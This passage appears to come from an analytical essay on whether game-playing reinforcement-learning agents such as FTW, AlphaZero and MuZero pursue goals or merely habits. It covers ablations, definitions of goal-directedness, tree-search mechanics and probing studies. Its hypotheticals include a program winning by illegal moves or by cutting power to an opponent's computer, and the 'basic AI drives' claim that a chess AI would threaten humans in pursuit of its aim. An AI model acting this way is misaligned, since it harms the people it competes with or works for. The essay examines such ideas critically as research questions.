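The main text of the 2018 preprint gives only the 25 percent figure and leaves the fixed map to the supplement. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* reports that the testers' fixed-map wins also appear in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself. Yet the fixed map is the part of the study that most supports the view that FTW only had habits.

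On that view, FTW had learned to turn a layout into a route and then ran the same route every time. People can discover and exploit this if they play one map for six hours, but not if they get a new map every five minutes. The variety of maps in the tests would then hide the agent's predictability instead of showing that it is flexible. The design of the two tests gives this some support. All the maps were new to the agents, so the main difference between the tests was how much the testers could learn. The 25 percent therefore partly measures how hard it is for people to work out an unfamiliar maze and an opponent's routes through it within five minutes.

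But preferred routes are compatible with playing to win. A player who always takes a short path between two bases is predictable, but also efficient. Chess players have favorite openings that rivals prepare against, and nobody concludes that they don't want to win. The testers also had an advantage, because they could use what they learned over six hours of games while the agents' networks stayed the same. A player who could not learn between games would eventually lose to such opponents, whatever it was trying to do.

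These explanations differ over what FTW did during a game in which the testers kept getting through. The screen showed the state of the flags, so the agents had some sign that their defense was failing. An agent that wanted to win, in Soares's sense, should try another patrol or approach when its usual one stops working. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the testers' strategy in detail but not how the agents responded to it. The consistent losses suggest that FTW adjusted too little to matter. It may have tried alternatives that failed, or it may have kept playing the same way. The evidence also comes from a single map, chosen for its complexity, which FTW may have played less well than most.

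The games on changing maps are evidence against the simplest kind of habit. If FTW had always left its base empty after picking up a flag, for example, two professionals looking for weaknesses would have noticed and exploited this on any map. They found no such trick in twelve hours of practice. The regularities they could exploit seem to have been tied to the map's layout, and FTW had worked out its routes through that layout without training on it. If this was a habit, it was a very general one, such as finding an efficient way between the bases wherever they are. FTW pursued flags competently on new maps but adapted poorly to opponents who had studied it.

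### The ablations

Jaderberg and colleagues built up to the full agent in steps, in both the indoor and the outdoor series. The simplest agent had an ordinary memory network and played all four positions itself. It received only the final result and learned nothing.

Adding the default points of Quake III enabled the agent to learn, but its rating leveled off below that of strong human players. A player gets 6 points for a capture, 5 when a teammate captures, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, and 1 for an ordinary tag, a pickup or a return. Six ordinary tags are therefore worth as much as a capture, and a player loses no points when the opposing team captures. An agent can collect many points this way while its team loses. This may be one reason for the plateau, since later versions improved when the points were replaced.

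The next version kept the default points but replaced self-play with the population of 30, raising the fetch score from 9 flags to 14. This is the only ablation that changed the breadth of the training, since the agent now met other players from the population instead of copies of itself. But the population also allowed evolution to tune the learning rate and other settings, which the self-play version could not do, so either change could have produced the improvement.

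The cleanest comparison replaces the default points with evolved reward weights and keeps the rest of the setup the same, including the network and the variety of maps and companions. With internal rewards that followed what won games, the agents' fetch score rose from 14 flags to 23, in a game where tagging and defense are useless. This gain supports the idea that FTW was pursuing its reward events, and that its ability to win depended on how well evolution had chosen them.

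The two-timescale memory brought the largest gain, from 23 flags to 37. FTW's network has a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that at first updates every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The slow part predicts the signals that the fast part will use until the next update. Training penalizes the fast part for departing from the prediction, which encourages runs of consistent action, but it can still depart when new observations make that worthwhile. The network can also write records to an external memory and look them up later. The reduced version appears to lack the external memory as well, so the comparison does not show which of the two features mattered more.

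FTW's use of its memory is the best evidence of how it managed on maps it had never seen. When it first explored a new maze, the network mostly retrieved memories of its own path. Later in the game, in almost the same place, it instead retrieved its memory of entering the opponents' base. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly used memories formed at those entrances. Only agents with the two-timescale design waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a well-known human tactic. Because the maps were new, all of this required a procedure for learning a map during play and then using what had been learned.

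The researchers also tested whether the network's internal state contained knowledge of the game. They trained simple classifiers to answer 40 yes-or-no questions from that state, such as whether the agent has the flag, at each of five points in time around the present, which makes 200 features. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, the classifiers scored 91 percent at detecting when both flags lay dropped in the field using FTW's state, and 70 percent using the state of the self-play agent trained on default points. One neuron was active exactly when a teammate held the flag. Such features mean the same on every map, which helps explain why FTW's play transferred. They don't settle whether the agent had a goal, because an agent that only had habits could use the same information to select which habit to apply.

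*Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later tested the memory design again, more narrowly. It kept FTW's other components and training, changed only the recurrent structure, and measured win rates against the built-in bots, also on procedurally generated levels.

Every version in a series trained on the same distribution of maps, so the ablations can show what the rewards and the network contributed when the maps were varied, but not what the variety contributed. They do show that variety was not enough by itself. The self-play agent with default points trained on the same endless supply of mazes as FTW and collected only 9 flags in fetch, fewer than the scripted bots. Testing whether variety was necessary would have required an FTW agent trained on one map, or on ten. In the 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues write that changing the layout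 forces agents "to acquire general strategies rather than memorising the map layout". That is a reasonable expectation, but the study has no agents trained on a single layout to check it against. Comparing the indoor and outdoor series does not solve this, because they differed in terrain as well as in the number of maps, which was unlimited in one and about a thousand in the other.

The journal version does not appear to have filled the gap. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues again draw training and test maps from the same distribution. Their announcement adds agents with delayed reactions and extends the methods to the full game of Quake III, with professional maps, more gadgets and other game modes. In early tests, the agents from this extension could play several modes and maps competitively.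 This shows that the training method works more widely, but it does not compare narrow training with broad training. Direct tests of breadth come from other environments, including a simplified grid version of Capture the Flag in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021).

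## The case that these agents had no goal, or none outside the game

*Chess bots do not have goals* accepts that among valid chess moves a program optimizes winning "or some proxy of it", but argues that a person trying to win would also do many things that chess programs never do. Such a person would protest if the opponent moved a rook diagonally, or might cheat in return. They would try to frustrate a nervous opponent, set traps for a weak one and look for another game afterward. The critique argues that a larger network or longer training would not produce any of this, because training never rewarded it and any part of the network that dealt with the world beyond the board would take up capacity that could have gone into better chess.

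Some of these observations are weak evidence that AlphaZero had no goal. It chooses only among legal moves, so it could not answer an illegal move with another, whatever its goal. It runs only when somebody starts it, so it could not seek out a game. The critic adds that the program does not know that successive boards belong to the same game. That may be true of a program given only the current position, but AlphaZero is given the last eight positions, MuZero is given a hundred, and FTW has a memory.

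The point about weak opponents is harder to dismiss, because AlphaZero could set traps for them using only legal moves. Its value estimates come from games against itself, so they predict results against an opponent of about its own strength. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, worth 0. Another sets a trap that a strong opponent would refute and win, but that four beginners in five would fall into and lose. Against a beginner the trap is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, yet AlphaZero should still choose the draw. This would rarely matter, since beginners make plenty of mistakes anyway. But it suggests that AlphaZero's goal, if it had one, was to get the best average result against a player like itself, which is narrower than beating whichever opponent it faces.

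### Two goals that agree on every legal game

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The critic's main argument in the post is that many utility functions look like "trying to win" as long as we consider only valid chess moves, but few of them still do in the real world.

Two of them can be called Any Means and Board Only. Any Means gives +1 for every game the program wins, however it wins. Board Only gives the same scores to games that someone other than the program set up and that both sides played by legal moves, and 0 to everything else.

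| Outcome | Any Means | Board Only |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers checkmate in a legal game | +1 | +1 |
| Draws a legal game | 0 | 0 |
| Gets checkmated in a legal game | −1 | −1 |
| Wins by moving a piece illegally | +1 | 0 |
| Talks a beginner into another game and wins it | +1 | 0 |
| Wins because it cut the power to the opponent's computer | +1 | 0 |

All 44 million of AlphaZero's chess training games fall in the top three rows, where the two functions agree. The result *z* in the training formula was therefore the same under both functions, and so was every adjustment to the network. Training could not have favored Any Means over Board Only, and a billion more games would not have changed that.

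There are also many more than two candidate functions. If each outcome in the bottom three rows can be worth −1, 0 or +1, 27 functions agree on all legal games, and only one of them is Any Means. With ten such outcomes, there would be 59,049. The critic concludes that training has no mechanism for extending "win" from the board to the world, and that people who expect this extension have not explained how it would happen.

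But counting functions does not tell us how likely each one is. Training may favor functions that are simple to represent, and Any Means is shorter to state than most of its rivals. The question hardly applies to AlphaZero, because it has no input that could show it a power cable and no output that could unplug one. It would be odd to say that AlphaZero is indifferent to the bottom three rows, as Board Only implies, when it has no way to represent them. The argument applies more directly to a system that trains on a narrow task and then gets access to a wider world.

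### The reply about small action sets

The MIRI staff member who answered the critic agrees that chess programs are harmless, but says this is "because they're not very general", meaning that they have very few possible actions, and not because they lack goals. One could list every move a chess program can output and check whether any of them could kill people, but a general system has far too many possible outputs for that. On this view a chess program would be equally safe whether it relentlessly pursued checkmate or pursued nothing, so its safety is no evidence about its goals.

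Another participant adds that MIRI used the comparison to claim that a superintelligent system would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that chess programs would escape from chess. The staff member has never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess program would become dangerous if optimized enough.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a skeptical post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, attributes something close to the critic's idea to Stephen Omohundro, whose paper on "basic AI drives" influenced much later writing on AI risk. According to the post, he held that a computer with the goal of winning at chess would threaten anything in its way, including humans, and would seek whatever improved its chances. AlphaZero is not evidence for or against this, since it could not have acquired resources even if it had pursued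 winning in the broadest sense.

The critic then gave up the idea that the number of outputs matters and proposed that the narrowness of training does. Suppose someone trains a language model to play chess. It can output any text, so the reply about small action sets no longer applies. The critic still expects it to acquire no preference for chess and no desire to win, in its actions or in its descriptions of itself, because training rewarded neither. At most it might learn some search routines that are useful elsewhere, or learn that it is good at chess. The prediction is clear and the model could behave otherwise, but neither side offers an experiment to test it.

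### Must a goal reach beyond the game?

The two sides therefore agree that chess programs play consistently on the board, do nothing off it and endanger nobody. They disagree about what it takes to have a goal. For the critic, a system is goal-oriented if a utility function with a simple description predicts what it does, including in the real world. Many real-world actions would help a chess program to win, and it ignores them, "not for a lack of intelligence", so "trying to win" doesn't predict its behavior beyond the board. The critic also considers a looser definition, under which a system has a goal if it moves toward an outcome more than away from it. The critic finds this definition so easy to meet that almost nothing follows from it.

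The staff member prefers to ask how coherent an agent is, meaning how robustly it pursues its objective, whatever that objective is. This question makes sense inside a single game, and AlphaZero does well by this measure.

The critic's phrase about intelligence is the weak point here. AlphaZero has none of the information or means it would need to influence a game from outside, so its failure to do so doesn't show what it would do if it had them. But for the same reason, those who think it has a goal have no evidence that the goal would extend beyond the game. If a goal has to extend that far, AlphaZero doesn't have one, however well it plays chess.

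The narrower definition suits the dispute about habits, because that dispute is about unfamiliar positions inside the game, where AlphaZero has the information and moves it needs. The wider definition bears on a different worry, that a trained system might carry its goal into a new domain. FTW comes a little closer to that case. Its controls allow many kinds of behavior in a three-dimensional world, and winning and collecting flags no longer went together in the game without opponents, although that game still took place in a Quake maze with flags.

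### A goal as a prediction about new situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher later at Google DeepMind, tried to explain what people mean by "goal-directed" in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically. One works out the best move from the rules by examining every continuation, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If we reverse the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that calling an agent goal-directed means we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking which behavior best achieves the goal.

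The same test gives mixed results for the DeepMind agents. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to score finished games, so it would probably find a win within its reach. But its value estimates would still be for ordinary chess and would mislead it the rest of the time. MuZero doesn't use the rules inside its search, so it would keep trying to deliver checkmate and would lose.

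MuZero's failure would resemble the table's, but it would be goal misgeneralization, because MuZero would still be competently pursuing checkmate. To distinguish MuZero from a table, a tester would have to keep the goal the same and change the position. No table could cover every chess position, so a program that plays well in new positions must be doing something more general than looking up answers.

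Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behavior also doesn't show that the agent has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's argument that any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed. The tic-tac-toe table maximizes the function that gives 1 for doing what the table says and 0 for anything else. Shah wants to exclude contrived goals like that one, along with "pick actions that start with the letter A", but admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. The chess critic tries to draw it by demanding a simple description.

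Shah also notes that we may say an agent pursues a goal either because this predicts its behavior very accurately or because we understand the agent too poorly to have a better model. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Anyone who knows that it trained by self-play can predict that it has never seen certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will handle them badly. We couldn't predict this just by assuming that it wants to win.

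Once the two professional testers knew the FTW agents' preferred routes on the fixed map, those routes predicted the agents' movements better than the goal of capturing flags did. On new maps, the goal predicted them better again. Knowing AlphaZero's algorithm does not help in the same way, because nobody can work out its next move from the training formula. But assuming that it will find a way to win lets us predict the result of most games against people.

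### Behavior or mechanism

Shah's test is based on an agent's behavior. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls this the behavioral account, on which explanations that mention goals should predict a goal-directed agent's actions better than other explanations do. Mechanistic or structural accounts depend instead on what happens inside the agent, such as whether it represents outcomes and compares them.

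The usual argument for the behavioral account is that we care about goals because of what agents do. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally dangerous and equally useful, so it would be strange to call only one of them goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* restates the position more cautiously and points out that even a purely structural definition would limit how a system can behave.

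Nobody ever observes an agent in every possible situation. A Go program that searches and the same program's network playing without search may both play well, and a few games might not reveal which is which. Knowing that only one of them examines future positions helps to predict what each will do in positions nobody has tried. Opponents of the behavioral account think this is reason enough to define goals by the kind of thinking that produces the moves. Its defenders accept that the mechanism is good evidence, but only because it allows us to predict behavior. For AlphaZero, MuZero and FTW, both sides would recommend much the same research, which is to test the agents in unusual situations and look inside them.

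### Goals in the eye of the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes that function. In the standard example, if a mouse in a maze keeps moving toward the cheese, we have grounds to say that it wants the cheese.

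If there is no cheese for a mouse to find, every path is equally good for getting it, so a mouse wandering at random behaves exactly like a mouse trying its best. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues assign a goal-directedness score of zero toward any outcome the agent cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting an outcome depends on how we set up the model. In a chess endgame where every legal move leads to a draw, AlphaZero's moves are no evidence about whether it wants to win.

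Their most general objection is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a margin, or to win in less than a certain time. Adding a condition always gives a new candidate goal, and the observed behavior may fit them all. AlphaZero's wins in 52 and 117 moves fit both "win" and "win unless that requires more than 200 moves".

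They add that the mathematics becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, because predicting one mouse requires a model of what it expects the other to do. Chess and Capture the Flag both involve agents responding to one another. Tests of trained agents can partly avoid the problem by using a fixed opponent, such as one version of Stockfish, which can be treated as part of the environment, like the maze. Human opponents who learn between games can't be treated this way, as the testers showed.

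They think that examining a network's internals does not solve the measurement problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. This is fairly weak evidence about game agents, because the networks were tiny and the classifiers used only raw weights, whereas most research on large networks examines activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input.

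Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it. They accept that such measurements can still be useful, so most of the dispute about game agents remains. If a chess program never gives up a bishop, one observer might say that it wants to keep its bishops, and another that it wants to win but overrates them. Although the observers chose these descriptions, the program's moves can show which one fits better. If two descriptions predict the same move in every position the program could ever face, no experiment can separate them and the choice is up to the observer. Any Means and Board Only are such a pair for AlphaZero, whereas "win" and "collect material" predict different moves in some positions.

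### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

A measure of goal-directedness also has to avoid confusing weak motivation with weak ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study that Shah co-wrote, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare an agent's actual performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

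GD = ( E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)] ) / ( max E[*R*(π\*)] − E[*R*(π₀)] )

Here *R* is the total reward on the task, E is the average, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is a policy that picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π\* with the same relevant capabilities as the agent. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its capabilities, even if it does the task imperfectly. A score above 1 would mean the testers underestimated its capabilities.

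The maximum is hard to estimate, and Everitt and colleagues do it by splitting a task into smaller ones. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, and can measure the blocks' heights only with noisy measurements, which it may repeat. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates one block's height when that is its whole job. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it were always that accurate, and compare this with the height of the towers it builds. Every model they tested took fewer measurements when the estimate was only a step in a larger task, and most scored below 1.

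Fetch, the game without opponents, allows a rough calculation for FTW, which brought home 37 flags per match against the specialist's 44. If a random player scores about 0 and the specialist's 44 stands in for full use of FTW's abilities, then

GD ≈ (37 − 0) / (44 − 0) ≈ 0.84

which would place FTW much closer to full use of its abilities than to chance.

The baseline of 0 is a safe assumption. Even if random players captured one flag, the result would still round to 0.84. The ceiling is much less certain, because the specialist is a different network with different training and may run through mazes better than FTW can. If FTW could capture at most 38 flags, its score would be 0.97, and if it could capture 50, its score would be 0.74. The choice of ceiling also matters for the version of FTW without the two-timescale memory, whose 23 flags give 0.77 against its own specialist's 30 but 0.52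 against the full specialist's 44. To apply the method properly, researchers would have to test FTW separately on skills such as crossing an unfamiliar maze and picking up a flag, then simulate a whole match from the results.

The calculation also assumes that the goal was to collect flags. Everitt and colleagues know the goal because they wrote it into the language model's instructions, and they point out that they measure directedness toward that goal only. Nobody gave FTW instructions. If the goal was to win, one capture was enough, and the weakest agent in the comparison, which averaged 9 flags, probably won nearly every match too. Both agents would then score close to 1. From the same matches, an observer could judge the two agents equally goal-directed or very different depending on which goal goes into the formula, which is an example of what Rajcic and Søgaard describe.

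### Checking actions against what the agent believes

An agent can also act sensibly on a mistaken picture of its situation. To catch such cases, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) test the agent's behavior and examine its internal state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move toward a goal square in grid mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with the whole maze shown as text.

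Arghal and colleagues first altered the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them or by swapping start and goal. The model did about equally well on the altered mazes, so it was probably not relying on accidental features of a layout. Then they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it toward the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

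To study the model's internals, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from its activations. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 percent of the cells and located the model and the goal approximately but seldom exactly. On average across maze sizes, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze as the probe reconstructed it. Those moves look more like errors about the maze than lapses in pursuing the goal. The 58 percent figure depends on the probe, which is itself often wrong.

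Most of this could be done with game agents. The classifiers that Jaderberg and colleagues trained on FTW's internal state were probes too. They also traced how FTW's value estimate depended on the image, and found that it responded to the flag, other players and the on-screen information. The next step would be to judge FTW's actions by what it had registered. Suppose FTW carries the enemy flag home but cannot score because an opponent has stolen its team's flag. If a probe finds that FTW had registered the theft, and it still waits at its base while the thief escapes, this counts against the claim that it was trying to win. If its state wrongly represented the flag as safe at home, running there was reasonable. A probe trained on both ordinary games and fetch could also look for signs that FTW knew it was alone, which affects how to interpret the 36 captures it didn't need.

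The method would add less to what we know about AlphaZero, because the program sees the whole board and outputs its own estimate of who is winning. That estimate guides the search, so its moves would largely match its estimates by design. A good chess equivalent of the useless key is a piece that the program could capture only by passing up a checkmate. The altered layouts would reveal less about FTW than about the language model, because FTW's training had already rotated the maps at random.

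Probes also don't show whether the agent uses the information they find. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to tell whether an agent has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. FTW would be convenient to test this way, because one of its neurons was active exactly when a teammate held the flag. A researcher could switch that neuron on while nobody held the flag and see whether the agent set off to escort its teammate. If it did, the agent was using the information, but this wouldn't establish that it had a goal, because a habit triggered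 by that neuron would produce the same response.

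## Whether search and network design explain the consistent play

The simplest explanation of AlphaZero's consistency is that it searches before every move. A search that takes its final scores from the rules of chess looks for a win from any position, familiar or not, as Stockfish's does. If this explanation is right, the network only suggests which moves to search first, and AlphaZero's persistence is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning instills. The network should also be much less consistent without the search, and an agent that never searches should not be consistent at all.

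### How the search picks a move

Each simulation moves down a tree of hypothetical positions. At a position *s*, it picks the move *a* with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations returned after trying the move. *P*, called the prior, is the probability that the network gives the move. *N*(*s*) counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts those that tried this move. The first term favors moves that have worked so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries them. A move's bonus grows while the search tries other moves, because *N*(*s*) rises and *N*(*s*, *a*) stays the same. With the constants that Schrittwieser and colleagues list, the factor *c* starts at 1.25 and reaches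 only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. One is a quiet rook move with a prior of 0.95, and every simulation that tries it returns 0.6, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. The other move is checkmate, but the network has overlooked this and gives it a prior of 0.05. An untried move starts with *Q* = 0. With *c* fixed at 1.25, the totals develop like this:

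| Simulations so far | Tried rook move | Tried checkmate | Total for rook move | Total for checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| 129 | 128 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 799 | 128 | 671 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The checkmate's total first exceeds the rook move's after 128 simulations, so the 129th simulation tries it. The game is then over under the rules, so the simulation returns a value of exactly 1. The rook move's total stays lower from then on, and all the remaining simulations go to the checkmate, which ends with 672 of the 800. AlphaZero plays it, although the network had given it a probability of one in twenty.

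A deeper win takes longer to find. Suppose the second move is instead a queen sacrifice that the opponent has to accept, after which AlphaZero can give checkmate. Because the queen is lost, the network values both positions between the sacrifice and the checkmate at 0.1. The search first tries the sacrifice on its 129th simulation and doesn't return to it until the 329th, and both simulations get 0.1. If the network then suggests the right move, the 687th simulation reaches the checkmate, and all later simulations follow the same line.

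After 800 simulations, AlphaZero has tried the sacrifice only 116 times and the rook move 684 times, so it would play the rook move. With about 1,370 simulations it would play the sacrifice, and in its matches against Stockfish it had time for millions. The shorter search would also help in training, because the network would learn to raise the probability of the sacrifice from 5 percent toward 14.5 percent, and the next search would reach the checkmate sooner.

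### Three designs

The search can correct the network in these examples because the rules give an exact result for a finished game. MuZero's search relies on its learned model instead. This search can consider illegal moves, although the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its games.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | FTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works out hypothetical positions | The rules | A learned model | It doesn't |
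| Value of a finished game inside the search | The exact result | The network's estimate | No search |
| Simulations per decision in training | 800 | 800 in board games, 50 in Atari | None |

MuZero's search would therefore handle the first example differently. If the network returned an estimate near 1 for the checkmate, the effect would be the same as with the rules. If it returned 0.55, the checkmating move would score lower than the rook move, and more simulations would not correct the error.

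FTW picks its controls directly from its network, so search during play cannot explain its consistency. FTW may also have had the most obvious routines of the three agents, since two professional testers learned its routes on a fixed map and then beat it regularly. This fits the idea that search makes play less predictable and harder to exploit, although the comparison is not quite fair to FTW, because nobody describes a similar attempt to exploit AlphaZero over hours of practice.

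### Removing the search

AlphaZero's network can also play alone, by choosing the move with the highest prior. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, a Google DeepMind study of chess, put the cost at about 1,000 Elo. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

or about 3 points in 1,000 games. Zahavy and colleagues mention the figure in a single sentence of their introduction and don't describe the test there, so it is best taken as a rough estimate.

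A network can be 1,000 Elo weaker than AlphaZero and still play well. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's policy network, without any search, has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. That is a strong rating even for a serious human player, and a network that had learned only disconnected habits would be unlikely to reach it. The rating doesn't show whether the network plays a little worse than the full engine everywhere or plays well in most positions and fails badly in a few.

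Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined what search contributes to MuZero. They trained versions that used search for some purposes but not others on eight tasks, which did not include chess: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pacman game with generated mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated control problems.

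The search can provide the targets that the network learns to imitate, choose the actions that generate the training games, and choose the actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues scaled the results so that an untrained network scored 0 and the full MuZero scored 100, then took the median across tasks.

| Targets for learning | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
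| One step of look-ahead | Network alone | Network alone | 46.7 |
| Full search | Network alone | Network alone | 68.5 |
| One step of look-ahead | Full search | Network alone | 66.7 |
| Full search | Full search | Network alone | 90.3 |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

On these tasks, search helped more during training than during the test. Using it throughout training almost doubled the score, even though the network then played the test without it. Adding search during the test contributed less than ten points, and by the end of training the network could do most of what search did on its own.

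Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen signs of this in Atari. Fully trained MuZero still performed well when they cut its search to a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy even when it trained with only 6 simulations per move, too few to try each of the 8 possible actions once. When they replaced search-based training with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

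The median does not reflect the two tasks out of eight where search during the test strongly improved results, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and 9 by 9 Go. Go is the closest of the eight to chess and shogi, because an opponent can refute a plausible move with one precise reply. Hamrick and colleagues also varied how deep the search went during training. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, so a fairly shallow search could teach the network much of what it learned, even in Go.

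Search helped much less with zero-shot generalization, the ability to cope with new situations without further training. When Hamrick and colleagues put agents from the small Pacman game into unfamiliar mazes, searching with the learned model raised their scores only slightly, and searching too long lowered them. Searching with the game's own simulator helped somewhat more, but even with this perfect model, search could not make up for a network trained on too few mazes.

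The search depends heavily on the network, as another of their tests shows. They replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at each step instead of following the network's suggestions. Performance fell sharply, even when the simulator supplied the true consequences of each action. In Sokoban, the agent did far worse than the network alone. The likely reason is that the value estimates were wrong for actions the network would rarely take, and breadth-first search led the agent to choose the ones whose value was overestimated.

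Search favors moves that lead to the highest value estimates it can find, so if the estimates are wrong in unfamiliar situations, a more thorough search can make the agent play worse. This counts against the idea that a search procedure can supply a goal to any network. AlphaZero's search uses exact results for finished games, but these protect it from wrong estimates only near the end of a game.

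### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

MuZero has a further weakness, since its search also relies on a learned model of what each action does. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predictions with what really happened. For a sequence of *h* actions from a given state, they defined the error as

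| Σ γᵏ *r*ₖ − Σ γᵏ *u*ₖ |

where both sums run over the *h* steps, *r*ₖ is the reward that the game actually pays at step *k*, *u*ₖ is the reward that the model predicts, and γ is the discount. If a sequence really earns 3 points and the model predicts 5, the error is 2.

Even for sequences that the agent itself would choose, the error was near zero only over a few steps and grew with each step after that. He and colleagues then took every possible sequence of eight actions in the cart task, and of four in the other two, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In the cart and landing tasks, a model from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about what the same agent would do later, when it had become better. Search won't find a better way of playing if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

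He and colleagues tested the search without the network's priors or value estimates. They gave every action the same prior probability and scored positions by playing on at random inside the learned model. This search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the cart task it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. With the priors restored and enough simulations, searching improved on the network's own play in the cart and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

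He and colleagues conclude that the priors save time and also keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In unfamiliar situations, search should help most when the best move is one that the network would normally dismiss, but MuZero's model is least reliable for such moves.

It is unclear how far this applies to board games, since He and colleagues didn't test any. In Go, search with MuZero's learned model worked about as well as AlphaZero's search with the exact rules, even when the searches were long, so the model must have been accurate enough for the positions that came up in those games. The much longer training may explain this, or the network's first choices may have been so good that the search rarely had to depart from them.

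### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without search might still look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer (the kind of network that also underlies language models) that represents each of the 64 squares separately. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved but a smaller version of Leela could not. Simple pattern recognition probably isn't enough to solve these.

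In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has foreseen the rook move, it should contain information about h4, and its choice should depend on that information.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position, for example by adding or removing one piece, so that the network rated the winning move lower. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the numbers for the square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, sharply lowered the probability of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the numbers for any other square usually had much less effect,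 except for the altered square and the destination of the first move.

They also found one component, an attention head, that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, could reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the destination of the player's next move from the network's internal state with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random settings.

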